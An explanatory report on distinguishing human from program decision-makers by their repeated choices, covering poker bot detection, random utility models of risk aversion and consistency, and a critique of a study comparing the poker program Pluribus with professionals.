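# Telling human from algorithmic decision-makers by their repeated choices

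## What the observer sees and what has to be decided

People and computer programs both make long runs of choices under risk, at poker tables, on chess sites, in markets and in laboratory games, and someone looking at the results later often cannot tell which was choosing. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how well observers can tell the two apart from the choices alone. In the plainest case, the observer has a poker account's screen name, a few thousand hands it played, the actions it took and the money it won or lost, and must judge whether a person or a program was playing.

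Players call such programs bots. In *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), Bloomberg's Kit Chellel says that anyone who has played poker online has probably faced one without knowing it. According to *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026), an anonymous analyst examined 24 million player-hands from three months of tournaments on one site, QQPK. In October 2026 the analyst concluded that bots had played about 17.5 million of them and published the names of 11,469 accounts. That is roughly 1,500 hands per account. The site had banned 724 accounts, and nobody independent has checked the analyst's longer list.

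The decision-maker is the human or program that made the choices. The record is the sequence of options, choices and outcomes. A behavioural signature is a measurable pattern in a record that differs between people and some class of programs. The definition is limited to a class because a pattern that distinguishes people from one program may not distinguish them from another.

Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya (2006), in *An initial implementation of the Turing tournament*, put the problem in a form that a computer can score, using repeated two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs called "emulators" produced artificial records of play, and programs called "detectors" read each record and gave a probability that people had made it. A detector's score was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer, averaged over all the records. Answering 0.5 every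 time, which expresses no opinion, scores about −0.69, and this was the baseline detectors had to beat. Assigning 0.9 to the correct answer scores −0.11, assigning 0.1 scores −2.30, and being certain and wrong scores minus infinity. The rule therefore penalizes overconfidence much more than doubt, which is appropriate when a verdict may cause someone to lose an account.

How much the observer sees depends on who the observer is. A site's operator has a record of every hand, while an outsider has only what tracking software has collected, usually without the private cards of players who folded. The operator also has evidence from reply times, mouse movements and anything the player typed. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes a commercial project that combined play statistics with connection addresses, hardware fingerprints and click timing. Its backers cancelled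 it despite promising results because they could not predict how well the finished product would work. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Both groups did equally well but clicked through the tiles in different patterns.

This report focuses on choices because they are often all an outsider can see. They also remain useful evidence when a person reads a program's advice off one screen and clicks it into another, since the mouse movements are then human but the choices are still the program's.

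### Risk attitude, consistency and outcome response

Risk aversion measures how much expected gain a decision-maker gives up to avoid risk. For example, a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average, so a person who takes a certain $40 instead gives up $10. The observer estimates risk aversion from many such choices. Many people give up some expected gain, while a program written to win as much as possible on average should give up none. That expectation is weak, though, because a program's author can build in caution, and a poker program that enters few pots will look cautious whatever the reason.

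Consistency is how reliably a decision-maker picks the option it values more. People get tired, misread the board, or try something for a change, so they sometimes choose against their own preferences, most often when two options are close. A simple program always returns the same answer to the same input. Strong poker programs, however, randomise on purpose, because an opponent can exploit a player who always does the same thing with the same cards. An observer who does not know this can mistake the randomness for human carelessness.

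Third, the observer can look at the outcome response, which is the change in later choices after a win or a loss. In poker, people change their play after a hand even though the next cards do not depend on who won it. Players speak of "tilt", a state of frustration in which a player abandons good strategy and usually becomes too aggressive. When the same options recur, as with a row of slot machines, the observer can count how often a choice repeats after a win (the win-stay rate) and how often it changes after a loss (the lose-shift rate). A program with no memory of earlier hands cannot respond to them. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, expected no outcome response from Pluribus, the program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but they found one.

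### Four kinds of program

Accounts run by a program with a fixed strategy play alike. In TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots*, a player looking for weak opponents noticed three accounts with nearly the same figures on dozens of statistics, such as how often each raised on the last card or stayed in until the players showed their hands. All three always bet the same amount and played for hours without a break. Their similarity revealed that they were bots, but one account alone might have passed for a disciplined person who had memorised a chart of starting hands.

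A program that learns from outcomes has no such fixed profile, because its choices drift as results come in. Arifovic and colleagues used several standard learning rules as emulators. In one, fictitious play, the program tracks how often its opponent has made each move and picks the best reply to that mixture. Another, reinforcement learning, makes moves that have earned high payoffs more likely. Both respond to outcomes by design, so a change in choices after a loss is not enough to identify a person.

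The Iowa Gambling Task, a standard laboratory test, shows the difficulty. In the version that *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes, a player draws from four decks. Decks A and B pay more at once but lose money over every ten draws, while decks C and D pay less at once but gain money overall. Any person or program that learns at all ends up moving towards C and D, but they may still differ in how fast they move and how much each penalty sets them back. Arifovic and colleagues found significant differences between their learning rules and people, the largest in coordination games, where players gain by settling on matching choices. They took the rules' settings from earlier literature without tuning them to each game, so a better-tuned learner might come closer to human behavior.

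A general language model has no strategy for the game written into it. It receives the options as text and returns a choice, which can change with the wording. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) covers repeated trust games, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to give back. ChatGPT-4 reciprocated more clearly when the prompt gave it a persona, whether the persona was selfish or unselfish. So an observer who has learned how a model behaves under one prompt may not recognise it under another.

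The last kind, the imitator, is a program trained or instructed to reproduce human choices. Centaur, one of the models that Rmus and colleagues tested, is a language model further trained on 10.7 million human decisions. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, used instructions instead. They told a language model that it was, for example, 2 out of 5 for altruism and 4 out of 5 for risk aversion, then adjusted the traits and scores until its choices matched people's as closely as possible. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough for a close match to 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from economic games. That is about one and a half decisions per person, so the method reproduces how a population chooses, which is easier than keeping up one person's habits over several thousand hands.

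### Why "rational or not" fails as a test

Economists call choices rational when they are consistent with some set of preferences. The observer does not know those preferences, so they cannot simply assume that algorithms are rational and people are not. The person who takes the $40 is rational if they dislike risk enough. Calling the choice a mistake assumes that the person cares only about average winnings.

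Programs also fail the test in their own ways. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), AI agents acted as shoppers, and superficial cues easily swayed their choices. Many people, on the other hand, are good at what they do. Rmus and colleagues gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three leading models of 2025, and the models' results were statistically level with people's on 13 of them. An observer could hardly have told the models from the people by their scores on those 13 tasks.

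An older version of this mistake concerns Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) objects that "some human behavior is unintelligent, and [...] some intelligent behavior is inhuman". A machine can differ from people by performing worse or better than they do, and a test that looks for departures from the optimum can't reliably detect either difference.

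*CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, handles this by sorting its signatures into two types: human patterns that go together with doing the task well, and biases, which a good performer need not show. An agent may therefore look unlike a person because it is bad at the task, or because it is very good at it but lacks a bias. The sensible yardstick for the observer is how far a given record lies from the range of choices real people make in the same task.

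### A group, an account, a single choice

Much of the published evidence compares groups, and a clear difference between groups can be almost useless for classifying an individual. Suppose that people change their choice after 60% of losses on average and some class of programs after 50%, and that individual rates in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With a thousand of each, the difference would be statistically clear. But an observer who compared one random person with one random program, and guessed that the one that changes less often is the program, would be right about 68% of the time.

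Classifying one unlabelled account is harder and needs a separate test, on decision-makers new to the classifier. Haaf and colleagues pooled 13 professionals into a single average "Human" to compare with Pluribus. They suggested that signatures might be used to label unknown players but left the accuracy of such labels to future work. Even the detectors of Arifovic and colleagues classified whole experimental sessions, each containing the choices of several pairs of players, rather than individuals.

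A third question is whether a program made one particular choice, and the record as a whole may not answer it. Almost any competent player, human or program, folds a seven and a two, so that fold doesn't help tell them apart. A person who consults a program on one hand in twenty can have averages that all look human, even if the program made the decisions with the most money at stake. Likewise, the analyst's count of 17.5 million bot-played hands at QQPK presumably includes every hand from every suspect account, so it would be too high if people sometimes played in place of their bots.

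### Counting the mistakes

A classifier usually gives each account a score for how machine-like it is, and the observer flags every account above some threshold. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accounts, 100 are programs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of programs that the observer flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of people the observer wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are programs, here 10%. The chance that a flagged account is a program depends on all three rates. Here it is 90 out of 135, or two in three, and it falls as programs get rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts were programs, the same test would flag five or six people for every program it caught.

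Lowering the threshold catches more programs but also accuses more people. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier gives a random program a more machine-like score than a random person. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The lose-shift example above has an AUC of 0.68. On the 13 tasks where models and people performed equally well, Rmus and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.55 from performance alone and 0.88 from measures of how each decision-maker went about the task, though some of those measures came from clicks rather than choices. An AUC of 0.88 is a good ranking, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many honest customers would be banned.

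False alarms also affect some people more than others. Some detection methods for online games tend to confuse bots with "hardcore" players, who play for very long stretches, according to *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (2016). A false-alarm rate that averages 5% could be much higher among the most devoted customers.

The QQPK analyst tried to check for false alarms by running the same filters on a similarly sized database of tournaments from PokerStars, another site. Mullan reports that they found no matches, and that much looser filters picked out three players, who looked like ordinary amateurs. This is good evidence that the original filters rarely flag people who play like PokerStars customers, but QQPK draws mostly on Asian markets, and its human players may have different habits. The check also doesn't show what share of bots the filters catch,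 because if any of the PokerStars accounts were bots, the filters missed them all.

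## Measuring risk attitude and consistency from choices

A player who takes a sure $40 over a gamble worth $55 on average may dislike risk or may have clicked the wrong button. To separate these explanations, economists fit a random utility model, which estimates risk aversion and consistency together. The model assumes a decision-maker values each option but compares the values imperfectly, and so picks the higher-valued one more often than not.

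The version that Haaf and colleagues applied to poker first converts each amount of money, v, into utility:

u(v) = v^(1−ω) / (1−ω), or log v when ω = 1

Here ω measures risk aversion. When ω = 0, utility is just money, and only the average payoff matters. When ω is positive, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a possible gain has to be larger than a possible loss to make up for it. A negative ω means a taste for risk. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

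The second step turns utilities into choice probabilities. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(λ × its utility), where λ is the consistency parameter. With two options, only the difference in utility matters:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × the gamble's lead in utility))

At λ = 0, the decision-maker chooses each of the two options with equal probability. As λ grows, they choose the option with the higher utility more often, and they make most of their mistakes when the two utilities are close.

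### A worked example

Suppose a player chooses between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or $10. At ω = 0.5, the formula reduces to twice the square root of the amount. The sure $40 has a utility of 12.65, and the gamble has an expected utility of 13.16, the average of 20 and 6.32. Because the gamble's utility is higher by about 0.51, a player with λ = 1 takes it about 63% of the time, and a player with λ = 5 about 93%.

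At ω = 1, utility is the logarithm of the amount. The sure $40 has a utility of 3.69 and the gamble 3.45, so the player leans towards the $40, taking the gamble 44% of the time at λ = 1 and 24% at λ = 5. As ω rises, the player's preference switches from the gamble to the $40 at about 0.64.

The observer estimates ω and λ from the choices, usually by maximum likelihood. For any pair of values, the model gives a probability for each choice in the record, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. Suppose a player faces the example three times and picks gamble, gamble, sure. This record has a probability of about 0.15 at ω = 0.5 and λ = 1, and about 0.11 at ω = 1 and λ = 1, so the first pair fits better. A computer searches for the pair that makes the record most probable.

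However many times a player repeats one choice, the observer cannot determine both ω and λ from it. A player with ω = 0.5 and λ = 1 takes the gamble 63% of the time, but so does a risk-neutral player with λ = 0.034. To tell them apart, the observer needs choices with different sure amounts. The first player takes the gamble 90% of the time against a sure $30, 63% against $40 and 27% against $50. The sure amount at which the player is indifferent, here $43.30, is the gamble's certainty equivalent, and it gives ω. How sharply the choices change around that amount gives λ.

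### Which choices are informative

If the gamble paid $100 or $50 instead, it would be better than the sure $40 at every ω. Taking the $40 would then be a mistake whatever the player's attitude to risk, so a choice between these options gives information about consistency but should give none about risk attitude. Haaf and colleagues estimate that most decisions in their poker records were of this kind. The better option depended on ω in only 21% of Pluribus's decisions and 23% of the professionals'. In the rest, either folding or playing on was better at every level of risk aversion.

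Their figures also show Pluribus taking the option that was worse at every ω in 22% of all hands. Pluribus beat professionals, so it seems unlikely that it blundered that often. More likely, the researchers assigned the hands different probabilities and payoffs from the ones Pluribus was using. The model cannot distinguish an observer's errors about the options from inconsistency in the player, so it counts both as inconsistency.

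Even a pair of gambles with no obvious winner can be uninformative. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) gives an example from a set of gambles that researchers often use. One gamble pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41. The other pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56. A mildly risk-averse chooser and a mildly risk-seeking one would both take the second gamble 74% of the time if each had a suitable λ.

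The choices offered also limit the range of risk attitudes an observer can measure. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reanalysed an experiment in which 253 Danes answered up to 40 questions about pairs of gambles. The preferred gamble in these pairs switched at values of ω between −1.84 and 2.21. Estimates outside that range come from the model's formula rather than from the answers. Three participants always picked the same side of the list, even when it offered a smaller sure amount against a larger one. The model could fit them perfectly as extreme risk-lovers who misclicked every time. A program that always clicked the right-hand button would get an equally absurd result, so it is worth reading the raw choices before trusting the estimates.

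### Repeated gambles and growing wealth

So far each choice has stood alone, but a poker player or trader carries winnings from one choice to the next. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, simulated agents with preset risk preferences who carried their winnings forward in the same way. They found that agents with different preferences become harder to tell apart as they get richer, because they start making the same choices.

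The gamble in the worked example shows why. A player with ω = 1 who starts with nothing values an even chance of $100 or $10 at $31.60. If the player already has $100 and counts it as part of the outcome, the gamble is worth $48.30. With $1,000, it is worth $54.04, close to the average payoff of $55, and the player chooses differently from a risk-neutral one only when the sure amount is between $54.04 and $55. Adding a constant to every payoff, as Haaf and colleagues did to keep the amounts positive, has the same effect, so an ω estimated on shifted payoffs can't be compared with an ω from another study.

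Price and Connaughton addressed this by designing gambles on which the agents would disagree. At every step, an agent chose between a known payoff and a risky one. For the two agents with the most extreme preferences, they calculated the known payoff that would leave each indifferent at zero wealth, then made the range of offers just wide enough to include both payoffs. They also set the average payoffs so that the best-performing agent's wealth would not tend to grow. They ran 100,000 simulations for each of five types of game, with five agents in each. The agents' wealth distributions overlapped less after 300 choices than after 30.

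That is encouraging, but the agents never made mistakes, and the comparison used their winnings rather than estimates of ω. An observer of real accounts sees noisier choices and can't pick the gambles.

The study also shows that a well-designed program need not be risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent does best in the long run when gains and losses are fixed amounts, but when they are proportional to current wealth, as for an investor who reinvests everything, the best agent maximises the logarithm of wealth (ω = 1). So an observer who finds ω near 1 in a market may be looking at a well-designed program rather than a cautious person. In the proportional case, the agents' choices don't converge as the agents get richer, which makes the observer's job easier.

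### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

In the standard model, raising ω can make risky choices more frequent, even though ω is meant to measure dislike of risk. With λ = 5, the player in the worked example takes the gamble 93% of the time at ω = 0.5 and 24% at ω = 1, but 46% at ω = 2 and 50% at ω = 3. At high ω, all the utilities are tiny, so the difference between them is tiny too, and the model predicts that an extremely cautious player will choose almost at random.

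Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) proved in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that if a model uses this utility function and adds independent errors of the same size to each option, the probability of the riskier choice always rises with ω beyond some level. This holds for every pair of gambles in which cautious people prefer one and bold people the other. In their example of a sure $5 against a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60, the rise begins at ω = 0.75, an ordinary level of caution. Larger stakes make the rise begin at a lower ω. Multiplying all the amounts in the worked example by ten lowers the turning point from about 0.92 to about 0.81.

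This means the choices no longer identify a single value of ω. At λ = 5, a player with ω = 0.75 and a player with ω = 1.2 both take the gamble about 29% of the time. With λ fixed at 5, no value of ω gives a probability of gambling below about 23%, so a player who never gambles gets an estimated ω near 0.92, however cautious they really are.

A record with many different choices reduces the problem, since two values of ω that give the same prediction for one pair of gambles may give different predictions for another. But some of the problem remains. On the Danish data, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated a single ω of 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with a model that doesn't have this problem. The gap was wider for the most cautious participants, with estimates of 1.46 and 1.87 respectively.

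### Why λ cannot be compared across players

The shrinking of utility causes a second problem, which matters more for using consistency as a behavioural signature. Near an amount v, one more dollar adds about v^(−ω) units of utility. At $40 that is a full unit when ω = 0, 0.16 when ω = 0.5 and 0.025 when ω = 1. Since λ multiplies utility, the same λ represents a different sensitivity to money in players with different ω.

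To see how much, we can offer each player a choice between the original gamble and a sure amount $3.31 less than the gamble is worth to them. Choosing the sure amount is then a mistake that costs every player the same $3.31.

| ω | Gamble's worth to the player | Sure amount offered | Gamble chosen at λ = 1 | λ needed for 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55.00 | $51.69 | 96% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | $43.31 | $40.00 | 63% | 1 |
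| 1 | $31.62 | $28.31 | 53% | 4.6 |
| 2 | $18.18 | $14.87 | 50% | 42 |

Suppose a player becomes more cautious, moving from ω = 0.5 to ω = 1, but remains exactly as good at spotting a $3.31 advantage. The model's estimate of λ will rise from 1 to 4.6, as if the player had also become far more consistent. Haaf and colleagues report that both ω and λ rose for Pluribus after a win or a loss, a pattern this fault in the model could produce by itself.

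Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur, in *Psychological parameters have units*, trace the fault to units of measurement and conclude that comparing λ between people with different risk aversion is "meaningless and forbidden". If money is in dollars, utility is in dollars to the power 1−ω, so λ must be in the inverse of that unit for the product of λ and utility to be a pure number. If a risk-neutral player (ω = 0) has λ = 2 and a player with ω = 1 has λ = 1, the first looks more consistent. When the same choices are recorded in cents, the first player's λ falls to 0.02 while the second's stays at 1, so the second looks more consistent.

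Olschewski and colleagues simulated an agent with a fixed ω and a fixed λ to show how this affects estimates. Across 10,000 simulated records of 60 choices each, the estimates of ω and λ had a correlation of about 0.7, even though neither trait changed. If an observer compares two records from one account and finds both estimates higher in the second, the difference may be due entirely to sampling error.

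The problem also biases the estimate of ω. A player who keeps making obviously correct choices looks more consistent, and with λ held fixed the model can fit this by lowering ω, which stretches the utility scale. Haaf and colleagues note that, for hands where folding was better at every ω and the player folded, the best-fitting ω is minus infinity. These hands, nearly half of their data, should not affect the estimate of risk attitude, but they pull it towards risk-seeking.

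### Repairing the model

One repair is a random-parameter model, in which the player's risk aversion ω varies randomly from one choice to the next and the player always picks the better option for the current ω. The probability of gambling is then the chance that ω falls below the switching point, which is 0.64 in the worked example. Raising the player's average ω can only reduce that chance, so the first fault disappears.

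Another repair converts utilities back to money before applying λ. The choice then depends on the gap between the gamble's certainty equivalent and the sure amount, and λ is measured per dollar for everyone. The table compares these repairs with the standard model on the original choice between $40 and the gamble. λ has a different scale in each column, so only the direction of change down a column matters.

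| ω | Standard model (λ = 5) | Certainty equivalents (λ = 0.15 per dollar) | Random parameter (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 62% | 66% |
| 1 | 24% | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 46% | 4% | under 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 2% | under 1% |

Under a random-parameter model, nobody ever picks an option that is worse at every ω, but real people do, so analysts add a small probability that the player chooses the wrong option by mistake. Certainty equivalents work well when one option is a sure amount, but Keffert and Schweizer found that they can fail when both options are risky. When they tested an even chance of 4,500 or 50 against an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000, the predicted share choosing the safer gamble fell again beyond ω = 1.67. Their own model uses the amount of money that must be added to the worse option to make it as good as the better one, and it gives the right direction for that pair.

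A third approach normalises utility for each pair of gambles, so that the worst possible outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. In the worked example, the gamble then always has a utility of 0.5, while the utility of the sure $40 rises steadily from 0.33 at ω = 0 to 0.60 at ω = 1 and 0.83 at ω = 2. However, a player's λ now depends on which outcomes were on offer, which makes it awkward to compare two accounts that have played for different stakes.

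Researchers disagree about how much any of this matters in practice. In *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) argue that when λ is estimated jointly with ω, it absorbs a common change in the scale of utility and leaves ω unchanged. They attribute distortions to imposing a single error scale on tasks of different scale. Keffert and Schweizer's results partly support this. When they forced all 253 Danes to share one λ, the standard model compressed everyone's ω into the range from −1 to 1. When they gave each person a separate λ, the estimates mostly matched those from the repaired models. So an observer who fits each account separately can probably use ω. But a λ that has absorbed the scale of utility no longer measures consistency alone, and comparing it between a person and a program still requires one of the repairs.

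The observer can check any model by simulating choices from a decision-maker with known ω and λ on the options in the record, then fitting the model to see whether it recovers those values. Olschewski and colleagues did this with 60 choices and a true ω of 0.2. With randomly generated pairs of gambles, the estimate of ω was off by 0.42 on average, and the estimate of λ was about five times too high. With pairs chosen so that the preferred option switched somewhere within a plausible range of ω, the average error in ω was about 0.1. Normalising utility made the estimate of λ far more accurate but did little to improve the estimate of ω, and sometimes made it worse. It is better to run this check on a poker record before accusing anyone, because the hands played may well be unable to support any estimate of ω.

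### Measuring consistency without a utility function

Since so much can go wrong with λ, measures of consistency that need no model of utility are useful. The simplest is how often the decision-maker chooses the same way when facing the same options twice. Drawing on several earlier experiments, Olschewski and colleagues report that people choosing between risky gambles do so around 75–85% of the time. In their simulations, 60 different choices gave estimates of λ at least as good as 15 choices repeated four times, so repetition is useful for this test rather than for fitting the model.

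Exact repeats of a choice are rarer in ordinary records than in laboratory experiments. A poker player will be dealt a king and a seven of different suits about 45 times in 5,000 hands, but in different seats, facing different bets from different opponents. The observer has to decide which differences to ignore. If the observer ignores something the program takes into account, such as the size of an opponent's stack, the program's perfectly regular choices will look inconsistent.

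The other approach is to look for contradictions between different choices. It goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, in which choosing one option when another was available reveals a preference for the first. Price and Connaughton cite a later result by Sydney Afriat, who showed that an analyst can construct a utility function to match a finite set of choices under fairly general conditions, which amount to the choices not contradicting each other. For example, a player who takes a sure $40 over the gamble, and on another occasion takes the gamble over a sure $45, has contradicted themselves if they prefer more money to less, and no value of ω fits both choices. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and then C over A has also contradicted themselves.

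The observer can measure inconsistency by counting the fewest choices that must be removed to leave a record without contradictions. This count means little without a comparison, because some records offer hardly any opportunity for contradiction. Suppose a player chooses between one gamble and each of five different sure amounts. A player who flips a coin for each choice will still be consistent 6 times in 32, or 19% of the time. With ten sure amounts, this falls to about 1%. The observer should therefore also simulate random choices over the same options and check how often they are consistent.

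A careful person may pass this test, and a program that favours whichever option appears first will fail it when the order changes.

### The geosteering experiment

*Man vs machine* (Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues, 2020) tested repetition directly in geosteering, the job of adjusting an oil well's path during drilling as instruments measure the surrounding rock. At a workshop in Norway, geoscientists played a simulated version on their phones. They made up to 14 decisions a round, each time changing the well's direction or stopping, and scored points for staying in the best part of an oil-bearing layer of sand. An automated system, DSS-1, played under the same rules with the same information.

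The second and third rounds were identical, including the hidden geology. DSS-1 drilled the same well both times. Of the 29 people whose results counted, only two showed partial consistency within the researchers' tolerance, and both scored much lower than DSS-1. Even the strictest standard for people allowed the two paths to lie up to half a metre apart on average.

DSS-1 repeated itself because its method always gives the same move for the same inputs. According to *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues, 2020), at each step DSS-1 takes 120 possible versions of the underground layers, finds the best continuation for each, and picks the next move with the highest average score. The people did vary, but they had about six minutes a round and an interface they had only just learned, and the researchers warn that the unfamiliar setting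 and the contest may have affected how they played. Some may also have changed their approach on purpose after seeing how the previous round ended. Experts doing their usual work would probably vary less.

People rarely repeat their choices exactly over a long series of difficult decisions, so exact repetition is strong evidence of a program. But a programmer can remove this consistency with a few lines of code, which makes inconsistency only weak evidence of a person. Suppose a program chooses between two options and randomly takes the one it rates lower 11% of the time. Given the same pair twice, it will make the same choice about 80% of the time, which is in the middle of the human range. Programs can also be inconsistent without anyone trying to disguise them, as when poker programs randomise to avoid exploitation.

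A program that errs at a flat rate of 11% will turn down an obviously better option as often as it gets a close call wrong, whereas people make most of their mistakes on close calls. The observer can look for this difference by sorting the choices by difficulty and comparing error rates. But a program can also draw its choices from the random utility model itself, with ω and λ set to values typical of people. Its repeat rate and the way its mistakes vary with difficulty will then match what the model predicts for a person, so neither test in this section will detect it.

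## Measuring the response to wins and losses: the Pluribus poker study

A program can match people on risk aversion and consistency, but it won't react to the result of the previous hand unless it is programmed to. Haaf and colleagues proposed using this difference to tell humans from programs. The observer estimates ω and λ again after the player has won or lost, then labels the player human or algorithmic by how the estimates have changed. To see whether this could work, the researchers compared Pluribus with the professionals it had played against.

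### The hands and the method

In Texas Hold'em, the game Pluribus plays, each player gets two private cards and first decides whether to play or fold, before any shared cards are dealt. Haaf and colleagues studied only this first decision. It comes soonest after the previous result, when any emotion should be strongest, and it avoids the complications of later betting.

The record covers 10,000 hands in 67 games. Excluding the first hand of each game, which has no previous result, leaves 9,933 decisions by Pluribus and 49,665 by the 13 professionals, who played five at a time. The researchers pooled the professionals' decisions.

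They then sorted the decisions by the same player's result in the previous hand. A loss meant losing more than the big blind, the larger of two forced bets that players take turns making. A win meant taking a pot that held more than the two forced bets. Every other result was neutral, including nearly every hand the player had folded at the start. Pluribus made 1,100 decisions after a loss, 1,284 after a win and 7,549 in the neutral state.

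The random utility model needs a chance of winning and an amount at stake for every decision, and nobody can calculate these exactly before the shared cards appear. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the chance of winning from the player's seat and identity and the strength of their two cards on a nine-step scale. They estimated the amounts won or lost with two linear regressions. Using these estimates, they fitted ω and λ separately to the decisions after a loss, after a win and after a neutral hand.

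### What they found

Across all hands, Pluribus folded 74% of the time and the humans 73%. Haaf and colleagues concluded that in the neutral state nobody could have told the two apart by how often they folded hands of similar quality. The fitted parameters differed more:

| Previous hand | ω, Pluribus | ω, humans | λ, Pluribus | λ, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.44 | 0.24 | 20.1 | 12.1 |
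| Loss | 1.21 | 0.07 | 119.2 | 7.3 |
| Win | 0.43 | 0.06 | 15.3 | 6.1 |

After a loss, Pluribus's ω rose to 2.8 times its neutral value (the paper gives 2.5) and its λ to about six times its neutral value. The humans' ω and λ both fell. Taken at face value, these changes mean that losing made the program more cautious and consistent, and made the humans bolder and more erratic.

According to the abstract, Pluribus became more risk-averse and rational after a "trigger", meaning either a win or a loss. The estimates support this only for losses. After a win, Pluribus's ω barely moved, from 0.435 to 0.428, and its λ fell by about a quarter. The humans' λ also fell after a win, but by a different amount.

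The humans' estimates are also hard to reconcile with their play. They folded more often after a loss than after a neutral hand, though the quality of their hands had hardly changed. Yet their ω fell, which would suggest they had become more risk-seeking. The fall is more likely due to the fault described earlier, in which correct folds of hopeless hands pull the estimate of ω towards risk-seeking. If people fold more of their bad hands after a loss, their ω can fall even if they are no more willing to take risks.

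The researchers report that all these differences are highly significant. But the only spreads they give for the estimates come from running the fitting procedure 35 times on the same hands. These spreads indicate whether the search for the best ω and λ settles on one answer, but not how much that answer would change with a different set of hands. Even across these runs, the λ estimate for Pluribus after a loss looks unreliable, with a standard deviation of 24, compared with less than 0.01 in every other condition.

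### Pluribus has no memory of earlier hands

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by the program's designers, Brown and Sandholm, explains how Pluribus chooses its actions. Before the match, it trained for eight days by playing against copies of itself, without using any human games. After each simulated hand, the training procedure calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and added the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. Actions with higher regret then became more likely. This training produced a "blueprint", a strategy for the whole game that gives each action a probability, so Pluribus may play two cards one time and fold the same two the next.

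During the match, Pluribus took its first-round actions from the finished blueprint. If an opponent bet an unusual amount, Pluribus searched for a better response using the cards and bets in the current hand. Brown and Sandholm call this a fixed strategy and say it does not adapt to opponents' tendencies. Every player started each hand with the same number of chips, so a loss also could not affect Pluribus by leaving it with fewer chips.

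Haaf and colleagues did not have the program's full specification. They suggest that its method of minimising regret might look like risk aversion in an economic model, or that a program could be written to grow more cautious after a surprising result. But Pluribus accumulated its regrets in self-play, and losing a hand to a professional added nothing to them. The 10,000 hands were the test match, which Pluribus won, but the researchers describe them as training data, which would allow that the program was learning as it played.

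Pluribus's own response to the previous result should therefore be zero, and any response the method finds must be an error or an indirect effect of something else at the table. After a loss, its estimated ω moved by 0.78, while the humans' moved by only 0.17. If the method can find a change of 0.78 in a player with no memory, a change of 0.17 in people doesn't show that they responded to losing. The results after wins are closer to what the method should find, with a change of 0.007 for Pluribus and 0.18 for the humans, but that may be luck, since it rests on one program and fewer than 1,300 decisions.

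### Where a false response could come from

Pluribus folded 8 percentage points more often after a loss than in the neutral state. With 1,100 decisions after a loss, chance alone would rarely move the folding rate by more than 3 points. The hands that followed losses must therefore have differed in some way that affects how Pluribus plays. Several explanations follow from how the game works, although nobody has tested them on these hands.

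One is the seating. The deal moves one place round the table each hand, so the player who acts first in one hand is the big blind in the next. Players fold most when they act first, because so many opponents have yet to act, and least as the big blind, because they already have money in the pot. So a player who has just folded is more likely than usual to be the big blind now, and one who has just won or lost a pot is less likely.

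Suppose a program with no memory plays 50% of its hands as big blind, 15% as small blind (the other forced bet), 40% as dealer, and 25%, 18% and 14% in the remaining seats, from the last to act to the first. It will fold about 77% of the time after a hand it played and 72% after a hand it folded, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the rates are 45%, 25%, 35%, 24%, 18% and 15%, in the same order, the gap is about 1 point. Seating could therefore account for most of the change in Pluribus's folding or for very little of it. Seating might also explain why Pluribus and the humans both folded more after wins and after losses.

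The opponents are another possible source, because their play may depend on the last hand even though Pluribus's does not. If they raise more after a big pot, Pluribus will face more raises and fold more often. Big pots are also more common when aggressive players are at the table, and the five professionals changed from day to day. More of the hands after a loss would then come from days when Pluribus was facing a lot of raises anyway.

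The network that predicted the chance of winning could make these extra folds look like risk aversion. Its inputs did not include the bets made before the player's turn, so a pair of nines got the same chance of winning whether nobody had bet or two opponents had raised. Pluribus treats those situations very differently. When it folded to the raises, the model would have counted the fold as turning down a decent gamble. The regressions for the amounts at stake did use the size of the pot, but they used its size at the end of the first round, which already partly depended on the decision they were meant to explain.

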